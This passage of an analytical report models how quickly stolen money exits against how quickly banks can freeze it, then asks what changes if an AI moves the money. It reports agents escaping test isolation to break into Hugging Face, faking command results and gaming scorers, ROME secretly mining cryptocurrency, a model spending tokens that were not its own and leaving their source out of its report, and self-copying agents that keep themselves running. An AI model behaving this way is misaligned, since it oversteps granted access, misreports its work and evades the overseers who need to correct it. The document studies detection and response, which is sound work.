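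The Arbitrum freeze prompted a similar argument among the network's users. Several thanked the council for saving the money, but some of the same people wanted it to publish rules on when it may act and who may ask it to. One pointed out that the power to impersonate an address can be used for more than recovering stolen money.

A temporary freeze would answer part of each objection. After a credible report, the issuer could block a wallet for perhaps three days, as Brazilian banks can with a suspicious Pix payment, and then release it unless a court extended the freeze. An innocent holder would lose access for days, but the issuer could not destroy the tokens in that time. The thieves who robbed Drift would have had only until the report reached Circle to convert their USDC, instead of until a court issued an order.

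## A timing model of exit and response

A freeze saves money only if it takes effect before the money exits, so a simple model needs just the response lag and the time to exit. The response lag, L, is the sum of four delays:

L = detection + decision + communication + execution

Suppose the company takes 20 hours to notice that its $40,000 is missing. Its bank spends two hours deciding that the complaint is genuine and another hour reaching the right person at the student's bank. The student's bank then needs an hour to block the account. L is then 24 hours, and instant communication between the banks would shorten it by only one hour.

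### Earlier models

Security engineers have long used models like this for burglars and saboteurs. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) introduced a method for calculating the chance that guards interrupt an intruder in time. *Users Guide for EASI Graphics* (Sasser, 1978) gives the example of a saboteur at a nuclear site where guards take four minutes to respond. An outdoor camera detects the saboteur only 30% of the time, but the saboteur still needs 7.6 minutes on average after passing it. A sensor at the building's door has a 97% detection rate, but by then the saboteur needs only 3.6 minutes on average. Guards responding to the door sensor will usually arrive too late, so the unreliable camera probably contributes more to the chance of interrupting the saboteur.

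In computer security, Schwartau proposed the rule that protection should last longer than detection and reaction combined. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, developed this into a game between an attacker and a defender. They also searched a database of security incidents for real timings. Across 150 incidents, organisations took an average of 198 days to discover an attack. Only five incidents had an exact time for the data theft, and in at least four of those the data was stolen before anyone discovered the attack.

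### Money that exits at a constant rate

The model should estimate S(L), the share of the stolen money still within reach after a lag of L. The simplest assumption is that the same fraction of the remaining money exits every hour. The share then falls in the same way as the radioactivity of a decaying element:

S(L) = exp(−L/m)

Here m is the mean time to exit. The table sets m to 9.3 days, Global Ledger's average time from a cryptocurrency theft to the last deposit, and to one hour, an assumed mean for a fast mule network.

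| Response lag | Share left if m = 9.3 days | Share left if m = 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 99.9% | 72% |
| 1 hour | 99.6% | 37% |
| 1 day | 90% | Almost nothing |
| 5 days | 58% | Almost nothing |
| 30 days | 4% | Almost nothing |

If money took 9.3 days to exit, cutting a filing deadline from 30 days to five would therefore raise the share of the money still within reach from 4% to 58%. If it took an hour, the new deadline would save nothing. Cutting the response lag from two hours to 20 minutes would then raise the share from 14% to 72%.

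The gain from 4% to 58% holds only if the filing deadline accounts for the whole lag and somebody freezes the money as soon as the report arrives. In the dated example, the student's bank took 28 days to become suspicious before the 30-day filing period began. With those 28 days added to both lags, the gain is only from 0.2% to 2.9%. The shorter deadline still saves about 15 times as much money, but most of the money has gone before the filing period begins.

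### Testing the formula

Global Ledger's data can test the formula. For this test, S(L) is the chance that a hack is still unfinished after L.

| Time since the theft | Finished, according to the formula | Finished, out of all 255 hacks | Finished, out of hacks with a known finishing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10% | 28% | 50% |
| 1 week | 53% | 42% | 74% |
| 29 days | 96% | 50% | 90% |

The formula predicts that 10% of hacks finish within a day, but 28% did. The first-day error is even larger in the last column, which is probably the fairer comparison because the 9.3-day average presumably leaves out unfinished hacks. Over a month, the formula's prediction is far too high for the full set of hacks, which includes the unfinished ones.

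A cluster of early exits could explain the first-day result. Suppose 22% of thefts exit after two hours on average and the other 78% after 11.9 days. The overall average is still 9.3 days, but 28% of thefts now exit within a day. A response after one hour would be in time for 91% of thefts, and one after a day for 72%. This difference of 19 percentage points is about twice as large as with a single constant rate.

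The cluster also changes what a late responder should do. Almost all the thefts remaining after the first day are slow ones, so a second day of delay loses only about six more percentage points. A responder who has missed the first day therefore has much less reason to give up, though there is still good reason to hurry.

Other criminals also differ widely in how fast they move funds. *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022) found that payments to ransomware-as-a-service groups, which supply malicious software to other criminals, typically left the receiving address within minutes or hours. Payments to users of mass-market ransomware stayed significantly longer.

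Goldsmith, Grauer and Shmalo (2019), in *Analyzing Hack Subnetworks in the Bitcoin Transaction Graph*, plotted the share of stolen money that thieves still held each day after six hacks, which is close to an observed version of S(L). They work for the tracing company Chainalysis and had its investigators' data. One of the two hacking groups moved its money out slowly. The other tended to hold its money and then cash out abruptly, and in one hack more than 70% left within a week after a long wait. Against that group, the first weeks of delay might let almost no money escape and the next few days nearly all of it, a pattern that no constant exit rate can describe.

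The formula closely matches one set of payments. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) studied emails that threatened to release sexual recordings unless the victim paid in bitcoin. The criminals held 2,252 payments for a mean of 5.5 days and a median of 3.8 days. If money moves at a constant rate, the median should be about 69% of the mean, which is also 3.8 days. However, these times end when the money first moved, which may be well before it exited. Many other patterns could also give the same median.

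### When money moves within minutes

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of Brazil's instant-payment system, Pix, is the closest published model. Its response lag also has four parts: the victim notices the fraud and decides to complain, the victim's bank opens the complaint, it notifies the receiving bank, and the receiving bank blocks the money. Notifying the receiving bank takes one to three minutes, but the simulation assumes that about a third of victims report the fraud after a median of 20 minutes and the rest after a median of five days.

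The simulated mules forward money after a median of three minutes, a figure taken from a real case. If half the remaining money left every three minutes, only about 1% would remain after 20 minutes. The simulation still recovered 9.6% of the disputed money, partly because banks can also block other money that later arrives in the mule's account. The official recovery rate for 2025 was 9.0%, but Zeimarani and colleagues had fitted the simulation to data from that year, so the match is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate.

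New rules for early 2026 sped up complaints and blocking. In the simulation, these changes raised recovery to 11.4%, while the real rate rose to 14.2%. The mix of cases changed over the same months, which may explain the difference. When the simulated banks also followed the money into the next accounts, recovery reached 23.7%, but there were no official figures to check this against.

On identical sets of simulated payments, the quicker procedures added about two percentage points and following the money added another 12. Following the money increases m in the formula, because money that has left the first account is still within reach. Increasing m can help more than shortening the lag when the victim has already taken hours to complain.

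In the simulation, staffing also affected the decision delay. A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious outgoing payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and the simulation assumes the payment goes through when that time runs out. With analysts spread evenly over the day, 52% of the alerts under one rule expired before anyone dealt with them. Moving the same working hours to busier times cut this to 2%.

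### Splitting the money

If banks stop a transfer 90% of the time, a thief who sends the $40,000 in one payment has a 10% chance of keeping all of it. If the thief instead sends 50 payments of $800 at once, as happens in some account takeovers, and the banks independently stop each one with probability 0.9, the chance that they stop all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

The banks still catch 90% of the money on average, and they have a 99% chance of catching at least 80% of it. If the thief splits the money, he will almost certainly keep some of it but is very unlikely to keep much, so whether splitting helps him depends on how much he needs.

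| Amount the thief needs | Chance of getting it with one payment | Chance of getting it with 50 payments |
|---|---|---|
| $800 | 10% | 99.5% |
| $4,000 | 10% | 57% |
| $10,000 | 10% | 0.1% |

Catching most of the money is therefore enough when the aim is to limit the victim's loss or when the thief needs a large sum, but not if $800 would buy something dangerous.

The calculation depends heavily on whether each payment is stopped or missed independently of the others. If all 50 payments go to accounts at one bank and its monitoring fails that afternoon, the thief may keep everything, just as with a single payment. Fifty accounts also take longer to check than one, so splitting the money can lower the chance of stopping each payment.

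The thief also needs 50 accounts. *MonLAD* (2022), which proposes software for finding laundering accounts in streams of transactions, argues that fraudsters have a limited supply of accounts and reuse them to save money. Not every thief splits the money. In the mixer thefts that Fu and colleagues studied, the money usually moved towards the mixer along one main chain of wallets.

### Repeated transfers

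A thief who needs money for months has to avoid detection repeatedly. If each monthly theft has an independent 10% chance of exposing him, he has a 28% chance of going a year undetected. Information from one theft can also make the next easier to stop.

Suppose a thief takes $40,000 on the second of every month from March to August, or $240,000 in total, and sends it all through the same cryptocurrency wallet. The student's bank reports the March theft on 29 April, 58 days later. If investigators identify the wallet before the May theft, and exchanges then block 90% of the money that comes from it, they save an average of $144,000, or 60% of the total, even though the report came far too late to save the March money.

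If an FIU took another nine months (roughly the estimated average wait in Switzerland) to analyse the report, all six thefts would be over. Reporting can therefore be much slower than the movement of the money and still be useful, as long as it takes less time than the whole series of thefts.

It also has to reveal something the thief will use again. Global Ledger found some of the same self-held wallets in the Bybit theft of February 2025 and in thefts from the exchanges WOO X and BigONE that July. In Brazil, mule accounts that received money directly from victims received it about 3.2 times a month in 2025, according to Zeimarani and colleagues. A Brazilian bank that flags its own customer for fraud must now reject that customer's Pix payments, apart from refunds, and the flag lasts five years.

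But *Towards Understanding Crypto Money Laundering in Web3* found that thieves used many laundering accounts on Ethereum for an extremely short time and then abandoned them. If the thief in the example had opened a new wallet each month, blocking the old one would have saved no money.

### Adaptation, false alarms and money already used

The formula treats m as fixed, but thieves can change it, and a faster response could lead them to make it shorter or longer. S(L) depends only on the ratio of L to m, so a thief who moves money twice as fast cancels out a response that is twice as fast. Juvinski and colleagues report that stablecoin freezes have led offenders to send money through additional wallets and services, which makes it harder to trace. Thieves may also slow down. Global Ledger's average time to the last deposit rose from about 8 days in the first half of 2025 to 10.6 days in the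 second, when victims were disclosing thefts sooner.

The formula also leaves out the harm to honest customers, so it would always favour freezing more money sooner. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that each wrongly refused payment does harm worth 50 reais plus 2% of the payment. With their least accurate detection software, a rule that automatically blocked the highest-scoring payments refused about 423,000 honest ones in 20 days. This harm and the remaining fraud losses totalled 7.8 times the amount victims stood to lose, so blocking nothing would have done less harm.

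S(L) is also only an upper limit on what a response can save, because whoever can freeze the money may not do so, as with Circle in the Drift theft.

Finally, a thief may get what he wants with money that someone can still take back. If he rents servers with a stolen card, the formula counts the payment as within reach as long as the cardholder can dispute it, even after he has used the servers.

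## What changes when an AI moves the money

The argument that slow reporting is useless against an AI has four premises:

1. The AI gets the money and spends it within hours.
2. Money is all it needs from the financial system, so it has no reason to come back.
3. Reports reach the authorities after the AI has used the money.
4. Learning later what happened cannot undo the result.

If all four are true, a report cannot change the outcome of the theft it describes. Nobody seems to have documented an AI stealing real money on its own initiative, so the evidence must come from related cases. These include an AI that mined cryptocurrency during its training, another that spent test tokens without permission, a large break-in by AI agents, and thefts simulated by researchers.

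### How fast AI agents work together

The best evidence of speed is a break-in by AI agents, which can carry out long tasks and execute commands without a person directing each step. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, run as agents, could attack software. It had tried to keep them off the internet, but some found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

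OpenAI's August technical report dates the agents' first command on a Hugging Face production server to 16:07 UTC on 11 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. About 1,200 agents had found each other through an improvised message board. They posted over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. A group that can organise itself like this could presumably operate hundreds of bank accounts at once, a job that would take a large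 team if people did it.

But the agents did not always finish quickly. According to a summary under the same title by Greenblatt (2026), they found a general way to cheat on their tests within four hours, then spent days trying to get round a check they believed the automatic scorer would run. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built that check. An AI with stolen money could similarly lose days taking precautions against monitoring that does not exist.

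The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's list of key events includes stolen credentials, source code and private data, but neither it nor Greenblatt's summary mentions any payment or theft of funds. The incident is therefore good evidence of how quickly agents can coordinate, but not of how quickly they could get money past a bank's checks.

### Simulated thefts

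Some money is protected only by software. A flaw in a smart contract can let an attacker withdraw other people's cryptocurrency without anyone's approval, and the loss is often instant and irreversible, according to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026).

Xiao, Killian and colleagues gave ten AI models 405 contracts that real thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025. The models worked on private copies of the blockchains, so no real money moved, and each attempt could last up to an hour. Together they produced working attacks on 207 contracts.

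The models' training data might have included accounts of some of these thefts, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts that thieves attacked after that data ended. Three of the models together exploited 19 of these contracts, a little over half, and took up to $4.6 million in simulated funds. Two flaws accounted for 92% of that value, so an AI that relied on such attacks for money might go a long time between large thefts.

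Searching for new flaws paid much less. In October 2025, two models examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, and both found two flaws, together worth $3,694. The cheaper model cost $3,476 to run, which left $218. That would pay for about three days of running the very active agent that Bollinger and colleagues described. Newer models would probably do better, and Xiao and colleagues expect the cost of finding a flaw to fall sharply.

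*CyberChainBench* (2026) tested later models. Claude Opus 4.7 had an exploit score of 42.3% at a cost of $4.45 per case, and DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% at $0.37 per case. The agents typically spent many steps working out a flaw before taking anything. Once they understood it, often after a small test transaction, they took as much as they could within the next few steps.

Anyone watching the real blockchain during such an attack would see almost none of the preparation. The only warning might be a test transaction, like the $90 the Bybit hackers moved a minute before their theft.

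### What software cannot hurry

AI agents can move funds between blockchains within seconds, according to MPost's *TRM Labs Report* (2026), which describes a study by the tracing company. In the student's case, an AI could log in to the accounts and buy the cryptocurrency almost immediately, but it would still need a person to use the cash machine.

The table separates the steps an AI would speed up from those that depend on somebody else.

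| Step | What an AI changes | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding where to send the money | Takes seconds | Very little |
| Running many accounts at once | Needs no extra staff | The number of accounts available |
| Working at night and on weekends | Never has to stop | Offices and services that close |
| Passing an identity check | Changes little, because the check expects a person | Finding a willing person or convincing documents |
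| Moving money under a bank's limits | Can use every account up to its limit | The limits and any cooling-off period |
| Obtaining computing power | Places the order sooner | The supplier's checks, spare capacity and delivery |

An AI can partly make up for limits on how fast each account can send money by coordinating many accounts. Suppose each account can send $10,000 a day and the AI has $1 million to move. One account would need 100 days, but 100 accounts could move it all in a day. Like any thief, though, the AI would first have to collect those accounts, which could take weeks.

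An AI's ability to work without rest is probably a larger advantage than it looks. Instant payments and blockchains run all night, when many of the people who would have to approve a freeze are off work. The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank gained several days by choosing a weekend. An AI could act just as easily at any hour, although a human gang can also work in shifts.

The first premise is therefore plausible when the money is already in cryptocurrency and the AI wants something it can rent online. It is much weaker when the AI has to move a large sum through banks or wait for somebody to deliver processors.

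### Computing power without a payment

An AI that needs computing power may not have to buy it. *Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, an AI agent that a team at Alibaba trained partly by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. During this training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations for a blockchain.

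The team first suspected an outside hacker or a badly configured network. But the alerts recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the team compared the alerts with the training records, the traffic consistently coincided with periods when ROME was running code. ROME had diverted processors from its own training to mining cryptocurrency. It had also opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer, which could have allowed remote access. None of this was in the task instructions or necessary to complete the tasks.

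The team attributes the behaviour to side effects of the training. Its account gives no dates or amount mined, and no evidence that ROME intended to spend the coins. The case is therefore weak evidence that an AI would try to accumulate money, but it is more useful as evidence of who might notice. New coins come from the blockchain, so there was no robbed customer to complain and no bank payment to report. The firewall detected the mining because it monitored the machines.

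The Hugging Face agents also obtained resources without any recorded payment. They used login credentials that other people had accidentally published and ran commands inside a server that another customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. Even an instant suspicious activity report would not have helped, because there was no payment to describe.

Other AIs might need to make payments repeatedly. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) examines whether an agent could earn its own income, rent its own servers and keep itself running. The agent can do so only if its expected revenue covers its operating costs, which continue for as long as it runs. It therefore has to keep using some payment system, although it may be able to pay in cryptocurrency and never use a bank.

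The second premise therefore fits an AI that needs one large purchase. It fits poorly if the AI takes computing power directly without paying, and bank reports are useless in that case. It also fits poorly if the AI has a monthly bill, but each bill gives investigators another payment to look for.

### Who noticed, and when

The third premise is mostly right about reports. If the AI steals from a smart contract, there may be no report until somebody exchanges the proceeds at a regulated firm, and there may never be one. But other kinds of warning can arrive sooner.

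At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that exposed its agents, nearly eight days after they ran their first command on Hugging Face's server. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, so detection took up about 97% of the time between that command and the start of the shutdown. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion earlier and disclosed it on 16 July, but did not know whose agents were responsible.

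OpenAI had also received warnings before the attack on Hugging Face began. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to the same kind of test, where agents were already using a shared software store to exchange messages. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after a second alert, OpenAI took the store offline, and it restarted the tests two days later. Faster monitoring would not have corrected the June decision, and it would not help a bank if an analyst sees the right alert and closes it.

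The delay was much longer when an OpenAI model spent tokens that did not belong to it. The model, an internal research version, was working on a cryptocurrency trading program during training and had to put contracts on Sepolia, a network where programmers test software with tokens that have no monetary value. It needed some of these tokens to pay the network's fees, but OpenAI had not given it a funded wallet, according to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*.

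The model checked 362 addresses and found an account with enough tokens and a publicly known key. It briefly considered whether using the tokens was ethical, decided they were effectively abandoned, and spent some of them. Its final report did not disclose where the tokens came from.

Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that this happened on 26 June and that OpenAI discovered it on 25 September. That gap of 91 days is longer than the 58 days the student's bank could take to file its report. Nobody had lost anything of value, so nobody had much reason to complain. An AI that took small sums from neglected accounts might also go unnoticed for months, even if the accounts held real money.

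Judging by these cases, the company running the AI may well be the first to learn that the AI has misused money. The company has records of what the AI did, which a bank does not. But someone at the company has to read those records, and they don't cover what the AI does after it escapes to somebody else's computers.

### What late knowledge changed

In the Hugging Face incident, agents copied private data and source code. Finding out afterwards could not erase those copies, but OpenAI could still take away the agents' access. By 25 July, 12 days after the attack ended, it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

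Reconstructing the first attack sooner might have prevented a second break-in. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a stored key and some code left over from the earlier attack, and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software store. A reconstruction by 18 July, five days after the first attack ended, would have come far too late to protect Hugging Face, but OpenAI could still have removed the key before the agents used it.

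OpenAI could act on what it learned because the models were running on its own machines. If an AI had already paid to copy itself to servers that nobody could identify, the same discovery would have been less useful. The fourth premise therefore depends on what the AI bought, who controls it, and whether investigators can find it by tracing the payment.

### Payment systems for agents

Banks may not have to infer an AI's involvement from odd payments if agents identify themselves. *SoK* defines an autonomous financial agent as software that uses a language model to plan and carry out transactions without a person approving each one. The software must also have lasting access to money or a means of payment, and deal with outside systems such as payment networks and other agents. The definition covers agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets and agents that use a customer's ordinary payment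 credentials, but not trading programs that follow fixed rules.

Banks have long had to check who their customers are, and the industry now talks of doing the same for AI agents, under the name "know your agent". In September 2026, Zhuoqun Bian, president of the Chinese technology company Ant Digital Technologies, called this the next compliance challenge, according to *‘Know your agent’* (Gordon, 2026). The checks were still at the pilot stage two months later. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) lists trials by Visa, the payment software firms BILL and Billtrust, and Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain business.

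One difficulty is that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a printer for up to $200, but it spends $900 on rented servers. The payment comes from the right account with valid credentials, so it may look to the bank like any other online purchase.

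A useful record would identify the agent, the person or company responsible for it, what it may buy and how much it may spend. The bank could then refuse the $900 payment without deciding whether the agent was misaligned, hijacked or confused. If a payment did go through, an investigator could start with the name of the responsible person or company. It is unclear how much of this banks record today.

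The agent should not keep the record of what it did. Greenblatt reports that over 7% of the transcripts in the investigators' data showed false command results, because agents had worked out how to make it look as if they had run something else. These were small, easily noticed tests, and the investigators saw no successful change to the original transcripts in the period they studied. The model that spent the test tokens left the tokens' source out of its report without altering any log. A bank's or payment network's record would be harder for an agent to change.

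Agents could also have spending limits built into their wallets. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes wallets that are smart contracts and can follow flexible rules. According to MPost, TRM Labs recommends transaction limits, audit trails and monitoring for unusual activity. These controls would limit the damage if an agent within the system made a mistake or exceeded its instructions.

Registration would do much less against an AI that avoids it. Such an AI could use a person's account without revealing that software was making the payments, or hold cryptocurrency in an unregistered wallet. Marino (2025) argues in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that access to cryptocurrency creates kinds of harm that access to ordinary money does not, partly because it gives an agent anonymity. Registration might still help indirectly, because if most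 honest agents identified themselves, an account that behaved like software but claimed to belong to a student would stand out more.

### An AI with no reason to hurry

All four premises concern an AI that moves money quickly, but a slower one might be harder to catch. It could do lawful work, such as writing software for clients, and spend the income gradually. *The Agent Economy* presents a similar arrangement as a benefit, with agents that would sell services, pay their own operating costs and hire other agents without depending on a human sponsor.

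*Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that the parts an AI agent would need to stay in business already exist, including wallets, rented servers and ways to earn revenue. This doesn't show that an agent could combine them and keep going for months, but the possibility deserves to be taken seriously.

Suppose such an agent earns $200 a day and spends $75 on running itself. After 320 days it has saved $40,000, the amount the thief took from the company. Nobody has lost money, so there is no complaint to start a recall. The payments match what the bank expects because the agent's own work has set the account's normal pattern. As long as the income is lawful and the purchases have an ordinary purpose, the bank may have no grounds for a report, in which case filing within an hour instead of 30 days would make no difference.

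Patience can also improve the AI's chances of staying hidden. In a hypothetical case where lawful work cuts the monthly risk of exposure from 10% to 1%, the chance of staying hidden for a year rises from 28% to 89%. An AI with time to spare might therefore prefer earning money to stealing it.

The slow route also carries risks for the AI. The AI has to find customers and keep them satisfied, and its costs could rise above its income. If it uses a bank, somebody must hold the account, and that person could take the money or ask questions. A crypto wallet avoids this problem. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that the blockchain's basic rules give nobody a way to disable one. But the AI still runs on a computer, and whoever controls that computer can switch the AI off.

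*Self-Sovereign Agent* also considers agents that copy themselves so that the group survives if one copy stops. Ten copies at $75 a day each would cost $750 a day, so the group would need more income and leave more payment records. If each copy had its own wallet, though, an investigator might see ten small businesses with no obvious connection.

Better identity checks are more promising than faster reports against an AI that waits before moving money, because they could reveal that no person is running the business, and banks would have months to carry them out. But a bank that is satisfied with the account holder's identity may have no reason to check again. After 320 quiet days, the agent could spend its whole $40,000 in one afternoon, and the bank would see an established customer making a large purchase.

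## What slow tracing can still achieve against a fast AI

By February 2022, American investigators had recovered more than 94,000 bitcoin that a hacker stole in 2016, according to the IRS's *Two arrested for alleged conspiracy to launder $4.5 billion in stolen cryptocurrency* (2022). A suspicious activity report filed 58 days after the theft would have reached investigators years before they recovered the bitcoin. A report about an AI's payments could likewise stay useful for years, or it could become useless within days, depending on what people want to do with it.

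### Recovering money nobody has spent

In the four cases below, the authorities secured most of the money weeks or years after it left the victim.

| Victim | Money left | Seizure or court order | Time between | Share secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of Portland, Oregon | 21 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 26 days | All of it |
| Colonial Pipeline | 8 May 2021 | 7 June 2021 | 30 days | 85% of the bitcoin |
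| Workers' union in Massachusetts | January 2023 | March 2025 | About 26 months | 83% |
| Bitfinex | 2016 | February 2022 | More than five years | Over 78% of the bitcoin |

Colonial Pipeline, which delivers much of the fuel used on the American East Coast, paid about 75 bitcoin to criminals who had broken into its network. The company quickly told the FBI, and investigators followed the ransom through several transfers on Bitcoin's public ledger. They found 63.7 bitcoin at an address whose private key the FBI held, so it could move the coins; without the key, investigators could only have watched the address. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency* doesn't explain how the FBI got the key.

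The ransom was worth $4.4 million when Colonial paid it, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ seizes $2.3 million in cryptocurrency payments from Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack* (2021). The FBI seized 85% of the coins, but the price of bitcoin had fallen, so they were worth only about half of what Colonial had paid.

The Bitfinex hacker, Ilya Lichtenstein, sent 119,754 bitcoin from the exchange to his own wallet. According to the Justice Department's *Bitfinex Hacker Sentenced in Money Laundering Conspiracy Involving Billions in Stolen Cryptocurrency*, he then deleted login credentials and log files from the exchange's network, but he couldn't delete the transfers from the blockchain. Over the next five years he laundered about 25,000 of the coins, some of which reached accounts that he and his wife controlled. Investigators searched the couple's online accounts under a warrant and found the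 wallet's private keys in one of them. Laundering those coins probably led investigators to the much larger number he hadn't moved.

Money sent by bank transfer can also be recovered late. A Massachusetts union lost $6.4 million after an email that appeared to come from its investment manager gave it the wrong bank account, according to the Justice Department. The government filed a claim to the money in June 2024, and in March 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office (2025) announced the court's order for about $5.3 million.

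These cases are a poor guide to how often investigators succeed, because governments announce only the money they seize. According to Global Ledger, only about 7% of the money stolen in the 255 hacks of 2025 had gone back to victims.

The largest theft on record shows how a slow court recovery depends on a fast freeze. On about 29 October 2026, hackers took some $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, more than four times the amount stolen from Bybit. Tether and Circle froze about $2.7 billion of it immediately afterwards, according to Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea’s Binance Hack*. An official quoted in Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea* said the Secret Service had identified and frozen some funds within minutes. In November, a court authorised the government to seize or restrain $1.2 billion, and the Justice Department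 then filed a claim to over $1.1 billion in USDC. The court case could take years without losing any of that money, but it could not have begun if the hackers had swapped the USDC for ether before the freeze.

Recovering money from an AI would have no fixed time limit either. It would remain possible as long as the AI had money left and somebody could obtain the key or persuade a bank or issuer to block the funds.

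### Finding the computers and the suppliers

If an AI spends stolen money on servers, the hosting company can identify the rented machines and switch them off. Investigators might follow stolen stablecoins to a payment processor, ask the processor which business it paid, and then ask that business which customer account received the credit. These requests could easily take two months, but the result is useful if the AI is still running on the same servers when the last answer arrives.

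If the AI moves to a new host every week, the same two months of work lead investigators to about eight abandoned accounts. They still have to work out where it went next, which is easier if it pays every host from one wallet. The hosts' logs might show where it copied its files, but only until the hosts delete those logs.

Processors the AI has bought stay traceable for longer than rented ones. The supplier knows where it delivered them, and a room full of processors needs a large power supply and someone to maintain it. An investigator who gets the address six months late may well find the machines still there.

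The best recent example of a late seizure of rented computers is the case of a North Korean scheme that the FBI calls FaceStealer. The hackers hijacked people's messaging accounts and invited their contacts to fake video meetings. They played recorded webcam footage of someone the target knew, faked a technical fault, and offered a "fix" that installed malware. The scheme had stolen more than $400 million over 18 months when the Justice Department announced that it had seized cloud infrastructure supporting it, according to Mint. The FBI also seized more than 900 of the webcam videos.

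The seizure couldn't help people who had already lost money, but it should make new fake meetings harder to stage unless the hackers kept copies elsewhere. Mint doesn't report how investigators found the infrastructure, so payment records may have contributed little to the search.

### Identifying the people who helped

A person who lent an AI a bank account can usually still be found years later, whereas a server can disappear in a minute. The bank has the person's name in its records and must keep any report on the account for five years. The helper may be able to tell investigators what the AI asked for, how it paid and where it had equipment delivered. If the arrangement is ongoing, the helper can also end it.

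Like an AI, North Korea's remote workers need somebody else's identity. The government sends thousands of people abroad to get IT jobs by deceiving employers and uses their wages to fund its weapons program. According to the Justice Department, four Americans and a Ukrainian identity broker have pleaded guilty in cases involving these workers and North Korean cryptocurrency thefts. An AI would probably need similar helpers to get a salary or a bank account, and investigators could look for them in much the same way.

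Many late complaints can also add up to a case that none of them would justify alone. In December 2025, Indian investigators working with the FBI arrested six people over an illegal call centre in Noida that had deceived more than 600 Americans. By then, complaints to the FBI had linked the network to over $48.7 million in losses, which encouraged the Indian authorities to pursue it. Most of the complaints presumably arrived too late to save the victims' money.

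However, the person at the end of a money trail may know nothing about the crime. Portland's stolen money went to an account in the name of a New York law firm, which the city sued in April 2025. The city dropped the suit soon afterwards because the firm had cooperated with the FBI and provided information suggesting that it was also a victim, according to *City Recovers $6.7 Million From Scam That Targeted the Water Bureau* (Peel, 2025).

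### Establishing that an AI was responsible

Payment records alone will rarely prove that an AI moved the money. Lichtenstein used computer programs to make many transactions in a short time, so an investigator who treated speed as a sign of AI would have been wrong about him. Stronger evidence would come from the machine that issued the payments, including the model running on it and the instructions given to that model.

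The payment trail is useful here mainly because it can lead to that machine, but investigators have to follow it before the machine's logs are deleted. Suppose a hosting company deletes logs after 90 days. If a bank files its report on day 58, investigators have 32 days to trace the payment to the host and ask it to keep the logs. If an FIU takes nine months to analyse the report, the host will already have deleted them, though it may still know who opened the account.

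Finding out whether a person or an AI carried out a theft is useful even after a year or two. Arresting a human thief may end the matter, but if the thief was an AI, its developer needs to know whether the same model is running elsewhere and whether the same training has produced others like it. OpenAI learned 91 days late that a model had spent tokens without permission, which was presumably still soon enough to check its other models for the same behaviour.

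In the United States, the government can take the money without convicting anybody. It can bring a civil forfeiture case, which is a claim against property rather than a person, as *Byteing Back* (Cioffi, 2026) explains. To win, the government must show that the property is more likely than not subject to forfeiture.

Cioffi's example is the US government's claim to 127,271 bitcoin, worth about $15 billion when the claim was filed in October 2025. Prosecutors link the coins to scams run from forced-labour compounds in Cambodia by the Prince Group, whose chairman, Chen Zhi, kept the keys himself. According to the Justice Department's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, the coins were already in American custody while Chen was still at large. China later detained him, and the case against the bitcoin continued in Brooklyn.

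The union recovered its money through a default judgment, which a court can give when nobody defends a case. An AI would presumably lose by default too, unless a person claimed the money on its behalf.

The government still has to identify the property adequately. In June 2025 it sued for cryptocurrency worth $7.74 million, which the Justice Department's *Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against Over $7.74M Laundered* linked to North Korean IT workers. The authorities had frozen or seized the assets in 2022 and 2023. According to fnnews (2026), a judge granted only part of the claim, refusing forfeiture for every cryptocurrency address but one because the others were not reasonably identified. Even with the extra time, the government had not fixed the weak link between those addresses and the crime.

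### Warning banks before the next payment

In February 2025, someone posing as an employee of a contractor on Portland's new water filtration plant got access to the city's payment system. The impostor replaced the contractor's bank details with those of a JPMorgan Chase account. On 21 March the city sent $6.7 million to that account, according to ENR's *How Portland, Ore., Recovered a Stolen $6.7M Payment Meant for MWH-Kiewit*, which relies on a city lawyer's affidavit.

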